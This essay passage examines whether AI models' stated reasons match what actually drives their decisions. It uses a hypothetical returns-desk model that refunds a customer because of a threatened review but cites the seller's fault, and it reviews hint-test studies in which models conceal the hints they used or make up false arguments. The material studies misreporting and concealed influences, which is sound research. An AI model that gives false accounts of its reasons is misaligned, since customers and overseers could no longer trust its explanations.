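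In the shirt case, the method would delete the threat because the explanation never mentions it. If the audit is any guide, the model would then refuse the return 69% of the time, and a customer with a good claim would lose her refund. Luo and colleagues assume that hidden influences are usually ones that should not count. That is true of the threat, but removing it does not ensure that the model will respond to the merits of her claim.

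### Supplying what the model says is missing

When a model refuses a request, it often cites something that is missing. Suppose the shirt model refuses a polite customer on the grounds that she has not shown that the shirt was torn on arrival. The company can add a photo of the tear from the day of delivery and ask again. If the model still refuses, the missing proof was probably not the real reason.

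Rastogi (2026) tested openly available models in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?* Each model answered a question by choosing one of several candidates, such as films, from short profiles. It then named a candidate it had ruled out and said what that candidate's profile lacked. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, said it had ruled out the film *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. The model chose that film when Rastogi added a sentence saying that the director died in 2010, but kept its original choice when the added sentence was an irrelevant one of similar length.

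The main result comes from three models and about 380 questions with four candidates each. In 25 cases, the model switched to the rejected candidate after being given the missing fact but not after the irrelevant sentence, and in 7 cases it did the reverse. This gives an odds ratio of 25/7, or 3.57, with a 95% interval from 1.54 to 8.26. The result held after a correction for Rastogi's twelve comparisons, and it held when any one of the models was left out.

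If directors' deaths influenced a model's choice, adding one to the profile of a candidate it had never mentioned should also have made it more likely to choose that candidate. Rastogi designed the experiment mainly to detect this effect, but with four candidates the difference, 17 cases against 6, was not significant after the correction. With six candidates it was significant, but only because of one model. Three additional models showed no reliable effect of either kind.

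In the strongest result, where the sentence was added mattered most, regardless of what it said. With six candidates, an irrelevant sentence drew the model to the candidate it had rejected but not to an unmentioned one in 36 cases, and to the unmentioned one but not the rejected one in only 9. The candidate a model explicitly rejects may be its runner-up, so a smaller push could be enough to change the choice. Rastogi checked this explanation as far as the data allowed and could neither confirm it nor rule it out.

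The missing fact and the irrelevant sentence also differed in how naturally they read, whether they named another candidate, and whether they mentioned someone's parents. Among the third of cases in which the two sentences read most alike, the odds ratio fell to 2.00, which chance could explain. A single-author preprint with this many qualifications is weak evidence, but it shows why a careful test at the returns desk should compare the delivery photo with an irrelevant one, such as a picture of the packing slip. Any attachment might make the model more lenient.

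Before adding a fact to a profile, the company should check that it is really missing. In about 32% of the specific rejections in Rastogi's pilot, the model's stated reason was the absence of a fact that the profile contained. Checking the profile is enough to show that such a reason is wrong, without running the model again.

Even if the model accepts the return after receiving the photo, that second decision doesn't prove what caused the first. Rastogi compares this to an experiment in which people chose between photos of faces and were then handed the one they had not chosen. At most 26% noticed, and the rest gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

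### Planted hints

Researchers can avoid guessing at the operative reason by planting it themselves. In a hint test, they give a model a multiple-choice question, ask it again with a hint that points to one of the answers, and keep the cases where the model switches to that answer. Then they check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. The threat in the shirt case is much like a hint, since it pushes the model toward a decision without bearing on whether the decision is right.

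*Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) traces this research to a 2023 demonstration by Miles Turpin and colleagues that features of a prompt can sway a model's answer without appearing in its explanation. For example, models sometimes relied on social stereotypes that their chains of thought never mentioned. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic tested whether models trained to reason at length before answering would disclose the hints they used. Some hints were innocent, such as the supposed opinion of a Stanford professor, and others suggested misconduct, such as a claim that the model had gained unauthorized access to the answer. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hints it used 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. For the potentially harmful hints, the rates were 20% and 29%.

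Claude's chains of thought averaged 2,064 tokens (the fragments of words that models process) when it concealed the hint and 1,439 when it disclosed it, which suggests that the models weren't leaving out the hints to keep their answers short. In a separate experiment, the researchers rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that matched the hints, and the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) reports that the models often made up false arguments for those answers. Making up an argument is closer to the shirt model's behavior than leaving something out.

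These rates are for models that are now old, and newer results vary widely. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran hint tests on twelve open reasoning models, which acknowledged the hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. They did so less often (53.9%) when the hint appealed to their tendency to agree with the user. Young also found keywords acknowledging the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young thinks the models suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that final answers are short and leave out most of the reasoning. Either way, a company that keeps only the reply to the customer loses much of the evidence.

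The disclosure rate also depends on how one judges whether a chain of thought has acknowledged the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026) applied three automated methods to the same 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and got three different rates. Some answers would also have changed without the hint, and a model can't disclose an influence that did not exist. Luo and colleagues explain that the Anthropic researchers corrected for this by dividing the raw rate by a factor of at most one, which raises it.

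Luo and colleagues also told two smaller models to ignore any opinion the user expressed. Among the answers that still switched to the hinted option, the share that acknowledged the hint fell from 22.5% to 1.9% for one model and from 12% to zero for the other. Perhaps most of the remaining switches were due to chance. But a model told to ignore something may also be less likely to acknowledge that it did not, which would matter to a returns desk that instructs its model to disregard threats.

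### Is silence about a hint unfaithful?

Zaman and Srivastava regard many such omissions as mere incompleteness and tried to support that view in three ways, mostly with small models.

They applied two other tests to chains of thought that a hint test had labeled unfaithful. One replaces the whole chain of thought with three dots to see whether the answer changes. The other makes the model unlearn single steps of the reasoning. For some models, more than half of these chains of thought passed one of the two tests. Passing shows that the reasoning mattered to the answer, but not that it gave the model's real reason. The shirt model might need to write something about the seller's fault before it can accept a return, even though it was the threat that made it look for a justification.

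Zaman and Srivastava then had the models answer each question 128 times. They reasoned that if a model leaves out a hint only because it has limited space, it should mention the hint in some of its attempts. When the hint came from a Stanford professor, one model was nearly 90% likely to mention it at least once in 16 attempts, while the others stayed below 50%. For hints hidden in the question's formatting, more attempts made little difference. This suggests that models sometimes omit a hint they could have mentioned. But the company has only one log entry for each return, so it doesn't help much to know that the model might have mentioned the threat in another attempt.

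In one test, they separate two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. For the direct route, they add the hint but keep the chain of thought that the model wrote without it. For the indirect route, they leave out the hint but insert the chain of thought that the model wrote with it. The indirect route had an effect even when the inserted text never mentioned the hint. The company could similarly take what the model wrote under the threat, place it after a polite request, and see whether the model accepts the return. If it does, the reasoning about the seller's fault helped to produce the decision. The model would then have used its stated reason, though only because of a threat that it did not mention.

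This evidence supports the narrower claim that a missing hint does not prove that everything else in the chain of thought is false. It doesn't show that the shirt model's sentence is faithful. In the audit, the model accepted almost as many returns when the seller was not at fault, so the fault it gave as its reason made little difference.

The automated judge that Zaman and Srivastava used to detect mentions of the hint was also poor. Only 36% of the mentions it flagged were real, and it flagged only 31% of the real ones. They repeated the tests that edit or unlearn the reasoning on chains of thought that contained no words from the hint, and their conclusions did not change.

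### When either reason would have been enough

All these tests can fail if a model has two reasons and either is enough on its own. Suppose a different model accepts 95% of returns when the shirt arrived torn and the customer threatens a bad review, 95% when there is only the tear, and 95% when there is only the threat. Removing either one makes no difference, so someone who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither mattered. If the company removes both and the acceptance rate drops to 5%, this shows that the model responds to each.

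Strictly, neither reason would then count as operative. It makes more sense to say that the two are operative together and that a sentence mentioning only the seller's fault is incomplete. Zaman and Srivastava similarly raise the possibility that a model may follow several lines of reasoning at once and write down only one.

The company should therefore add a fourth version to its audit, in which the customer tore the shirt herself and asks politely. Suppose the original model accepts 5% of these returns. It accepted 31% of the polite requests when the shirt arrived torn, so the seller's fault raises acceptance by 26 points (interval 19 to 33) when there is no threat, but by only about 4 points when there is one. The model responds to the seller's fault, but a threat mostly overrides it. If it instead accepted 31% of these returns, the seller's fault would make no difference when customers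 ask politely. The original three versions would give the same results for both models.

### Noise and careless edits

A model can give different answers to the same request, because companies usually run models with some randomness. Herrewijnen and colleagues therefore warn against treating a single run as evidence of faithfulness. They also point out that models can react to changes that mean nothing to a person, such as removing a comma. If harmless rewording alone moves the acceptance rate by ten points, a 4-point change after removing the seller's fault is very weak evidence that the model relied on it. The company can measure the effect of rewording by sending a fifth set of 200 requests with only the wording changed.

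Some edits also change more than one thing. When the company deletes the threat, the message also becomes shorter and more polite and no longer mentions reviews, and any of these changes could explain the drop in acceptance. Testing a rude message without a threat and a courteous message that mentions a bad review would help separate these explanations. Karvonen and colleagues used automated judges to discard experiments that changed several things at once. The judges also discarded behavior that shifted for no apparent reason, such as a story character's name changing from Sarah to Anna after a trivial edit.

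Removing a fact can also change the meaning of what remains, as Luo and colleagues acknowledge. If the company deletes every mention of the tear, the customer is threatening a bad review over a good shirt, and the model may accept or refuse because the message is strange. If the company deletes only how the shirt was torn, the model may infer, as many people would, that it arrived that way. The audit therefore has her say that she tore the shirt herself. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a similar problem in which models keep giving the same answer after researchers remove the relevant words, because they rely on what they learned in training.

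### What the audit says about the original request

The audit used 600 new requests, but the company may want to know why the model accepted one particular return last month. The table gives a rough answer if we assume the model always decides the same way on the same text. The model accepted 180 of the 200 variants with the threat and 62 without it, so at least 118 of the 180 accepted returns depended on the threat. At most 138 did, because the model refused only 138 requests without the threat. The share that depended on the threat is therefore between 66% and 77%. The same reasoning gives between 4% and 16% for the seller's fault.

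If the original request resembles the variants, the threat was probably necessary for the refund. But the model would have accepted about a quarter to a third of the returns without the threat, and we can't tell from the table whether this customer's was among them. Sampling error and randomness in the model's answers make these limits less exact than they look.

The company can narrow the question by resending the original message to the model, say 30 times with the threat and 30 times without. If the model accepts the return 28 times with the threat and twice without it, the threat was almost certainly necessary, provided the model, its instructions and the order history it sees haven't changed. If it accepts 28 times with the threat and 14 times without it, the threat clearly makes acceptance more likely, but nobody can say whether it decided this return.

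## Whether the reason bears on the act or on the one who acts

Suppose the tests show that the threat almost certainly produced the shirt model's refund. Those results are about how the model decides, and it isn't obvious that they change anything about the refund. A manager who reads them may still feel that the company paid out on false pretences and want its money back.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a government that taxes sugary drinks. The tax will help reduce child obesity, but the government acts partly because some of its members own shares in a company that sells low-sugar drinks. Voters who discover this have good reason to remove those members. It would be odd to repeal the tax for the same reason, since children would then drink more sugar because some politicians were greedy.

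### Can a motive make an act wrong?

Most modern moral philosophers would let both the tax and the refund stand. Van Zyl (2009), in *Accidental Rightness*, names John Stuart Mill, Immanuel Kant and W. D. Ross among those who argue that an act can be right regardless of the agent's motives. Mill thought that motives matter a great deal to how we judge a person, but not to the morality of her actions.

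Judith Jarvis Thomson defended this view with an example in *Self-Defense* (1991). A pilot asks whether he may bomb a town that contains a munitions factory and a children's hospital. Thomson thought it would be absurd to reply that he may if he would be aiming at the factory but not if he would be aiming at the children. To follow that reply, he would have to examine his own mind, when he needs to know about the factory, the hospital and the war. Similarly, a clerk who asks whether she may take back a torn shirt needs to look at the shirt, and nobody would tell her that the answer depends on whether she is afraid of a bad review.

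Scanlon (2008) argues in *Moral Dimensions* that whether an act is permissible is a separate question from how the agent decided to do it. He thinks people confuse the two when they feel, as many do, that their different aims make a terrorist who kills civilians act worse than a pilot who kills the same number while bombing a military target. Grover, in a review of the book, reports Scanlon's view that permissibility "rarely" depends on the agent's reasons, while the meaning of an act and blame both depend on them.

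This notion of meaning fits the refund well. If the company refunds the customer because it sent her a torn shirt, it is acknowledging a mistake, but if it refunds her because she might write a review, it is buying her silence. She might reasonably resent the second, even though she would be entitled to the same amount either way.

Her entitlement comes from what the seller did. If the model's motive could cancel it, she would lose her money because of something she had no part in and could not have known about. A customer does nothing wrong by saying she will truthfully describe a company's refusal to replace a torn shirt, so her threat does not make her responsible for the model's motive. Even if she had threatened to lie, the company could complain about that but would still owe her for the shirt.

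### Exceptions that intention might spoil

The older view is that intention can make an otherwise acceptable act wrong. According to McMahan (2009), in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War*, moral philosophers largely agreed until about forty years earlier that intention affects permissibility. They usually expressed this through the doctrine of double effect. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* says historians typically trace the doctrine to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of killing in self-defense. Even its critics tend to admit that it has strong intuitive appeal.

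In the traditional version given by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect*, an act with both a good and a bad effect is permissible if it meets four conditions. The act itself must be good or at least neutral. The agent must intend the good effect and not the bad one. The bad effect must not be the means to the good one. There must be a proportionately serious reason for allowing the bad effect.

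The refund passes the doctrine's test because its only bad effect is that the company loses the price of a shirt, and the model did not intend that loss. It was trying to avoid a bad review, which is a poor reason to decide who gets a refund but not an intention to harm anyone. The doctrine condemns people who aim at harm, and most shabby motives do not include that aim.

The doctrine of double effect might apply to some rule exceptions. For example, a hospital might use a model to check prescriptions against a maximum dose of morphine, and the model might let a doctor exceed the maximum for a dying man in severe pain, although the dose may shorten his life. Under the doctrine, the exception is permissible if the aim was to relieve his pain and wrong if the aim was to kill him. Thomson's side would reply that the man needs the same dose in either case and should get it.

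In practice, the facts would often settle this. A model that was aiming at a patient's death would tend to approve more morphine than the pain required, or to approve it for patients in little pain, and reviewers could condemn those decisions without asking about intentions. The philosophical disagreement affects the verdict only when a bad aim produces the same dose that a good one would have. A hospital that accepts the doctrine would then need to know the reason the model acted on to judge whether the exception was right.

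Optional favors raise a more ordinary difficulty. Suppose a company lets its model grant ten courtesy refunds a week to customers who have no claim to one, and the model gives them only to people with English-sounding names. A reviewer who looks at any single refund will find nothing wrong with it, and none of the customers the model turned down had a right to the money. But the model was wrong to choose on that basis. Scanlon's view allows for this, since he says only that permissibility rarely depends on reasons. But it means that reviewers can't always judge an exception from the facts of one case. They can judge the torn-shirt refund that way, because the company owes it to anyone whose shirt arrived torn.

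Van Zyl cites the virtue ethicists Michael Slote and Rosalind Hursthouse, who hold that motive is relevant when we assess an act as well as the person who did it. She examines an argument for their position that starts from the fact that an act can be right by accident if only its good consequences or its conformity with duty make it right. Someone who finds that unacceptable may say that the refund was not fully right, but it wouldn't follow that the company should reverse it. Taking the money back would be a new act that needs its own justification, and it would deprive a customer of money she has a claim to.

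### Credit for a right act

Philosophers say that an act has moral worth to the extent that the agent deserves praise for doing it. In *Moral Worth*, Arpaly compares two people who give the same amount to Oxfam, one out of compassion and the other because her accountant recommended it. The donations do the same good but don't reflect equally well on the donors. Even if it seems strange to ask whether a program deserves praise, we can ask the more modest question of whether a particular refund reflects well on the model that granted it.

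Kant's example is a grocer who charges fair prices because a reputation for honesty increases his profits. Kant doesn't dispute that the grocer does the right thing, but he denies that the act has moral worth, because the grocer's motive leads to fair prices only while they are profitable. The shirt model's case is similar. In both cases, a concern for reputation happens to lead to what the customer was entitled to.

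Arpaly argues that reliability would not be enough to earn the grocer credit. Even in a world where the profit motive always led people to act rightly, his honesty would seem accidental. She compares him to someone who reads *Lolita* for the scandal and so happens to read a great novel. Similarly, if only customers with torn shirts ever threatened bad reviews, the model would make the right decision about every threat, but the seller's fault would still have nothing to do with its decisions.

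Tal and Tierney (2023), in *Cruel Intentions and Evil Deeds*, describe two main camps on what moral worth requires. One says the agent must do the act because it is right, and the other says she must do it because of the features that make it right.

Arpaly takes the latter view. On her account, an agent deserves praise for doing the right thing if she does it "for the relevant moral reasons, i.e., the reasons making it right." Markovits (2010), in *Acting for the Right Reasons*, similarly requires that the agent's motivating reasons coincide with the reasons that justify the act. In the shirt case, the justifying reason is that the seller sent a torn shirt and the motivating reason is the threat, so the refund has no moral worth on either account.

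The audit in the previous section complicates this verdict. When customers asked politely, the model accepted 62 of 200 returns of shirts that arrived torn and 10 of 200 returns of shirts the customers had torn themselves. If it always decides the same way on the same text, at least 52 of those 62 refunds depended on the seller's fault. The model would therefore earn some credit for most of the refunds it gave polite customers, though it earned none for refunding the customer who threatened it. It also refused the other 138 polite customers whose shirts arrived torn, and their claims were just as good.

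The verdict also depends on what makes the refund right. If the company makes exceptions purely to keep its customers' goodwill, a model that grants a refund to avoid a bad review is responding to something close to the justifying reason. But then the man who tore his shirt on a fence should also get a refund if his threat of a bad review is serious enough. An owner who rejects that conclusion does not think goodwill is what justifies the original refund.

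Paulina Sliwa disagrees in *Moral Worth and Moral Knowledge*. She holds that an act has moral worth if and only if the agent does it out of concern for doing what is right and from knowledge that the act is right. Isserow (2018), in *Moral Worth and Doing the Right Thing by Accident*, recounts Sliwa's example of Jean, who gives a friend a lift to an important meeting to save her from embarrassment. Sliwa thinks it is a fluke that Jean does the right thing, since the same motive could have led her to do wrong if the only way to spare her friend embarrassment had been to kill the friend's ex-boyfriend.

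Similarly, a model at the returns desk that simply responds to a shirt being torn on arrival would refund this customer, but it might also refund someone who had bought a torn shirt at a discount from a bin marked "damaged". By Sliwa's standard, it would deserve no credit for either decision unless a concern for acting rightly also moved it. The original shirt model fails for a different reason. It may well have something like the required knowledge, since it gave a correct argument for the refund based on the seller's fault, but that knowledge did not lead it to accept the return.

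Philosophers disagree about whether moral worth requires knowledge. In *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, Neil Sinhababu describes two people who text a rabbi with a moral question. The rabbi answers one of them, and a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone happens to give the other the same answer. Only the first person gains knowledge, but Sinhababu thinks both deserve equal credit for acting on the answer. Huang (2025), in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*, finds this unconvincing. The dispute doesn't affect the shirt model, because both people in the example at least act on what they were told was right.

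Isserow holds that an act is non-accidentally right if and only if it meets two conditions. The agent must act from a non-instrumental concern either for the act's rightness or for the features that make it right. She must also competently bring it about as an act of that kind, which requires justified beliefs about what she is doing. Cara fails the second condition. She wants to do her duty, flips a coin to find out whether she must give to famine relief, and gives because it lands on tails.

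The word "non-instrumental" matters for language models. Even if the shirt model has to write about the seller's fault before it can accept a return, it uses the fault only as a means of giving in to the threat, so the refund is still right by accident.

The table applies these conditions to three versions of the model, all of which accept the torn shirt. Isserow's column shows only whether the refund is non-accidentally right, since she does not claim that this alone gives an act moral worth.

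| What moves the model | Arpaly, Markovits | Sliwa | Isserow |
|---|---|---|---|
| The threat | No credit | No credit | Accidental |
| The tear on arrival, with no thought of whether accepting is right | Credit | No credit | Not accidental, if it has good grounds for thinking it should accept |
| Concern to do right, plus a trustworthy supervisor's word that it should accept | No credit | Credit, if her word gives it knowledge | Probably not accidental |

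Companies may want the model in the last row even in cases where philosophers would not admire it. A model that accepts a return because a reliable supervisor said it should is doing its job, whether or not it knows what is wrong with the shirt.

Isserow also explains what we can learn about credit from a counterfactual test. Suppose she dives into dangerous rapids to save her poodle. It seems unfair for a bystander to deny her praise because she would not have done the same for a heavier dog, such as a Great Dane. It seems much fairer to deny it because she would not have jumped without an audience. In her view, only the second counterfactual reveals her motive for saving the poodle.

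By this reasoning, the model's refusal to grant the refund without the threat matters much more than whether it would have refused to refund a more expensive shirt, because the first is evidence of why it granted the original refund. Fearnley disagrees that such tests are only evidence, and argues that those who tie moral worth to the right reasons should adopt a version of the view that appeals to counterfactuals directly.

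Arpaly explains blame in the same way as praise, which helps to describe how the model treated the polite customers it turned away. Some people do wrong because they can't see what matters, like a mother who doesn't understand what is wrong with running her adult son's life. Others see it but are not moved enough by it, like Mary, who knows she should return a friend's book but doesn't want to go out in the cold. The model can clearly explain the seller's fault, so it is more like Mary, to the extent that either comparison fits.

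### When the hidden reason is the better one

A false justification can also make an agent look worse than it is. Arpaly's example is Huckleberry Finn, who helps his friend Jim escape from slavery in Mark Twain's novel. Huck believes, as his society taught him, that helping Jim amounts to stealing from Jim's owner. He looks for a reason not to turn Jim in, finds none, and decides to turn him in. When the chance comes, he can't, and he concludes that he is weak and might as well be bad.

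Huck explains his behavior by saying he lacks the courage to do right. Arpaly thinks there is a better explanation. During their time on the raft, Huck has come to see Jim as a person like himself, and at one point he even surprises himself by apologizing to Jim. If seeing Jim this way is why Huck can't betray him, Huck acts for a reason that makes his act right and deserves praise for it, even though he blames himself and doesn't know that the reason is good or that he is acting on it.

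A model could be in the same position. Suppose another model accepts the torn shirt because the seller was at fault, but writes that "original condition" means the condition in which the customer received the shirt, so the return complies with the policy. A reviewer might find this reading strained and suspect that the model was looking for an excuse. Perhaps it was, as Huck was, because its instructions don't allow it to say that a rule should give way. Strained reasoning suggests that something other than the stated argument produced the decision, but the reviewer can't tell from the strain alone whether that something was good or bad.

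In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, Lazar distinguishes the ability to recognize and understand reasons from the disposition to act on them. An agent can be "terrible at understanding reasons" and still tend to do the right thing. He lists whether language models act for the right reasons as an open question. In *Moral Worth and Consciousness*, Robison argues against the popular view that an agent must be conscious of the facts that make an act right in order to deserve credit for it. If he is correct, being unaware of the reason it acted on would not by itself disqualify a model from credit.

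A model's defender can say that its real reason might have been better than the one it gave, but this claim needs the same evidence as the accusation that the real reason was worse. If the model with the strained reading accepts 92% of returns when the shirt arrived torn, 90% when the customer also drops her threat, and 6% when she tore it herself, its decisions closely track whether the seller was at fault, and the defense succeeds. The original shirt model, however, gave refunds to most customers who tore their own shirts and made threats. Its record gives no evidence of a better reason than the one it stated, which was already the best available.

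Even the good results leave a doubt that critics have also raised about Huck. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks that Huck is merely soft-hearted and can't bear to see a man in chains. On his reading, Huck does good by accident. A model might likewise accept returns because customers sound upset, as people who receive torn shirts usually do. Sounding upset would then be a proxy, a feature that usually accompanies the consideration that matters and can drive decisions in its place. The company can test this by having an upset customer admit that she tore the shirt. Twain's readers can't test Huck this way, which is one reason they still disagree about him.

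### People also misreport their reasons

An obvious reply is that people's justifications are no more faithful. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described asking 52 passers-by which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but almost four times as many people chose the pair on the far right as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when asked for their reasons, and virtually everyone denied it when asked whether position could have influenced them.

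Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often explain their behavior by working out what would plausibly cause it, rather than by observing what did. Herrewijnen and colleagues say something similar about language models. But the stocking experiment may differ from the torn-shirt case. If people examined the pairs from left to right and the last one felt softest, then "it felt softest" was a true report of why they chose it, and position was an earlier cause. The shirt model's explanation is more plainly false, since changing the fact it cites barely changes the decision.

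Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2026) note in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* that people also often struggle to give reasons for their judgments about proper behavior, even while they consistently enforce it. They attribute this to implicit norms, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation, which guide behavior but are hard to put into words. An experienced clerk may be able to tell which torn shirts arrived torn without being able to say how.

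In *The Judicial Decision* (1961), the philosopher Richard Wasserstrom distinguished how a judge reaches a decision from how she justifies it. A judge may start with a hunch, just as a scientist may get a hypothesis from a dream, and what matters is whether she can then support it. If we accept this for judges, it seems we should accept the shirt model's sentence as a justification and stop asking where the decision came from.

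This is a good argument for letting the refund stand, and reviewers who work from the facts already rely on it. It is a weaker defense of the model. A judge who publishes a justification is committed to it. If she rules for one buyer because the seller was at fault, she has to rule for the next buyer in the same position or explain the difference, and the losing side can hold her to that. The shirt model wrote that the seller's fault justified the refund, then refused a customer whose seller was equally at fault, so its justification did not constrain its next decision.

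John Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, argue that we may be holding machines to an unrealistically high standard because we overestimate how transparent human decisions are. We let people explain their decisions by what they believed and wanted, without asking for an account of their neurons. Zerilli and colleagues think the same kind of explanation should generally be enough for machines.

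The tests of the shirt model require no more than that. The company wants to know whether the model responded to the seller's fault or to the threat, as a manager might want to know about a clerk. Researchers test people under suspicion in much the same way. In an experiment published in 2004, Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan sent employers fictitious résumés with randomly assigned white-sounding or Black-sounding names. The résumés with white-sounding names received about 50% more calls for interviews. The employers were not going to admit this, and many may not have known it.

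Still, most managers would never run such a test on a clerk, so there is some unequal treatment to explain. Part of the reason is that a manager has other ways of checking a clerk. She may have worked with him for ten years and seen how he treats customers who can't do anything for him. He also knows that if he is caught giving in to bullies, he could lose his job or his reputation among colleagues who handle the same kind of cases. These checks are imperfect, and the employers in the résumé experiment were presumably subject to them too. But because of them, a manager rarely has to rely only on a clerk's word about his reasons.

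A model has few of these ties. Withdrawing it from the returns desk protects customers but probably doesn't deter it from dishonesty, and the next version may behave differently from the one the company knows. Lazar thinks aligning AI systems probably requires giving them something that functions like human moral character, and developers are trying to do so. If they succeed, comparing a model to a trusted clerk will be fairer, though the company would still need a way to check whether they had succeeded.

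A company can also test a model in a way it can't test a clerk, by sending it the same request 600 times with small changes. The model won't remember the earlier requests or become suspicious. When such evidence costs a few dollars and the more familiar kinds are missing, it is reasonable to ask for it from a model even though we would not ask for it from a person.

### A lie or an error

The model's sentence gives a false account of its decision, and people usually call someone who gives a false account of her own reasons a liar. But lying, as ordinarily understood, is saying something you believe to be false in order to make someone else believe it. The shopper who says she chose the stockings for their quality is mistaken, but she isn't lying.

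The shirt model seems closer to the shopper. If models have no special access to their own workings, as Karvonen and colleagues' results suggest, the shirt model may be unable to tell that the threat influenced it, in which case it can't be hiding this. Calling its sentence a lie would also assume that the model has the kind of beliefs and intentions that lying requires, which is disputed.

But an error can be a fault in itself. A warehouse worker who signs a form saying that he has inspected a parcel, without opening it, may have no opinion about whether the contents are intact. Even if they are, he has done something wrong, because his signature tells others that somebody looked. Someone who writes "I accepted this return because" similarly claims to know why they accepted it. The model could instead have written that the shirt arrived torn and that this justifies the return, which is true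 and which it can support from the order record. It could also have added that it can't be sure why it accepted the return.

The worker chose not to open the parcel, whereas the model may have had no way to look. If so, most of the responsibility for the false impression lies with the people who trained the model to explain itself so confidently, and with a company that asks for reasons and files the answers as if someone had checked them.

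The excuse is weaker if the model gives the threat as its reason in its chain of thought and then tells the customer that it accepted because the seller was at fault, since the model had its chain of thought available when it wrote the reply. A person who did this would be lying, and whether or not a model can intend to deceive, the company should treat the reply as it would treat a lie by an employee.

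The false reason probably harms the polite customer who was refused more than the one who got the refund. The customer who got the refund has her money, and what the sentence says about her shirt is true. The refused customer would have an excellent argument if she knew that the company had refunded an identical shirt because of a threat, but the false reason in the file keeps her from making it.

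After the audit, what the model knew also matters less, because the company now knows what drives its model's decisions. If it keeps sending customers the sentence about the seller's fault as the explanation for those decisions, its managers will be knowingly misleading them.

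## How courts treat right decisions with false reasons

Government officials also give false reasons for sound decisions, and courts have treated those decisions in several ways. A court may uphold a decision even though the official's reason was wrong, or refuse to uphold one that it has just called reasonable.

Some of the officials honestly gave a reason that turned out not to support what they did. Others, like the shirt model, gave a respectable reason that was not the one they acted on.

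### When the reason makes no difference

In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Helvering v. Gowran* (1937), a company gave a shareholder, Gowran, preferred shares as a dividend and bought them from him three months later for $53,371.50. The tax commissioner demanded more tax than Gowran had reported, on the theory that the company had redeemed the shares. The Board of Tax Appeals, which reviewed such demands, rejected that theory because the transaction was a sale, but upheld the demand on the ground that the dividend itself was taxable. The Supreme Court rejected that ground too, since Congress had exempted stock dividends from tax. It still ruled against Gowran, because the shares had cost him nothing and the whole price he got for them was therefore taxable income.

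The government first made this winning argument in the Court of Appeals, after the commissioner and the Board had each relied on a bad one. The Supreme Court applied a settled rule that an appeals court must affirm a correct decision even if the lower court "relied upon a wrong ground or gave a wrong reason." What Gowran owed depended on the tax statutes and on facts that both sides accepted, so the justices could work it out as well as the Board could. But because Gowran had not been able to answer the new argument before the Board, they let him ask the lower court for a chance to prove further facts.

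Nobody in that case had hidden a motive, but the defendants in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Michael Whren v. United States* (1996) said the police had. Plainclothes vice officers were patrolling a part of Washington, D.C., known for drugs when they noticed a Pathfinder with temporary license plates. According to Past Paper Hero's *Whren v. United States*, a summary for students, the Pathfinder waited unusually long at a stop sign, turned without signaling and sped off. The officers stopped it and saw two large bags of what looked like crack cocaine in Whren's hands.

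Whren and his co-defendant argued that the traffic violations were an excuse to look for drugs. They wanted courts to ask whether a reasonable officer would have stopped the car to enforce the traffic laws. The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously refused. The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches and seizures, and a stop is reasonable if the police have probable cause to believe that the driver has broken a traffic law. The Court held that "subjective intentions play no role" in that analysis.

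By this reasoning the shirt refund also stands. The tear corresponds to the traffic violation, and the threat to the officers' interest in drugs. But most drivers break some traffic law sooner or later, so the police can choose whom to stop. EBSCO's *Whren v. United States* reports civil libertarians' fear that the ruling would lead to racial profiling. The facts of a single stop can't reveal profiling, just as a single courtesy refund can't reveal that a model chooses customers by name. The Court answered that drivers who object to discriminatory enforcement should rely on the Equal Protection Clause, under which the officers' motive does matter.

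### When a court sends the decision back

The U.S. Supreme Court case *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) concerned managers who bought preferred shares in their own utility company while the Commission, which regulates American securities markets, was considering their plans to reorganize it. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company under the last plan. The Commission approved that plan only after an amendment made the managers, unlike the other preferred shareholders, give up these shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. It conceded that they had bought openly and at a fair price, but said it was applying the courts' existing rule against such trading by people in a position of trust.

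The Supreme Court found that the courts had no such rule for company managers. The Commission's lawyers then offered a better argument, that managers largely control the timing of a reorganization and that the Commission's long experience with reorganizations justified a strict rule. The Court accepted that the Commission had broad power to protect investors, but the Commission had not relied on its experience when it issued the order. The Court would judge the order "by what the Commission did, not by what it might have done."

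Justice Felix Frankfurter explained why the rule in *Gowran* did not justify upholding the order. Sending a case back is wasteful when the lower court reached the right result for a wrong reason and the appeals court can supply the right reason. But an appeals court can't supply a finding of fact that only a jury may make or a policy judgment that Congress has assigned to an agency. If the justices had upheld the order on the lawyers' argument, they would have been making the Commission's judgment for it.

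The Commission reconsidered and reached the same result in February 1945, this time reasoning that managers who buy shares during a reorganization have both the temptation and the opportunity to encourage the public to sell cheaply, and that nobody could practically prove that they had not done so. The U.S. Supreme Court upheld the new order in 1947. It explained that its first ruling had not decided whether the managers should get equal treatment, only that the Commission's reasons did not support its answer. It also required an agency to state its reasons clearly enough that a court need not "guess at the theory underlying the agency's action." Although the managers had won twice in the Court of Appeals and once in the Supreme Court, they did not get their shares in the new company. Lawyers have since read the 1947 opinion as giving agencies wide power to make new law while deciding individual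 cases, but Lawson and Postell (2024) consider it a weak foundation for that power.

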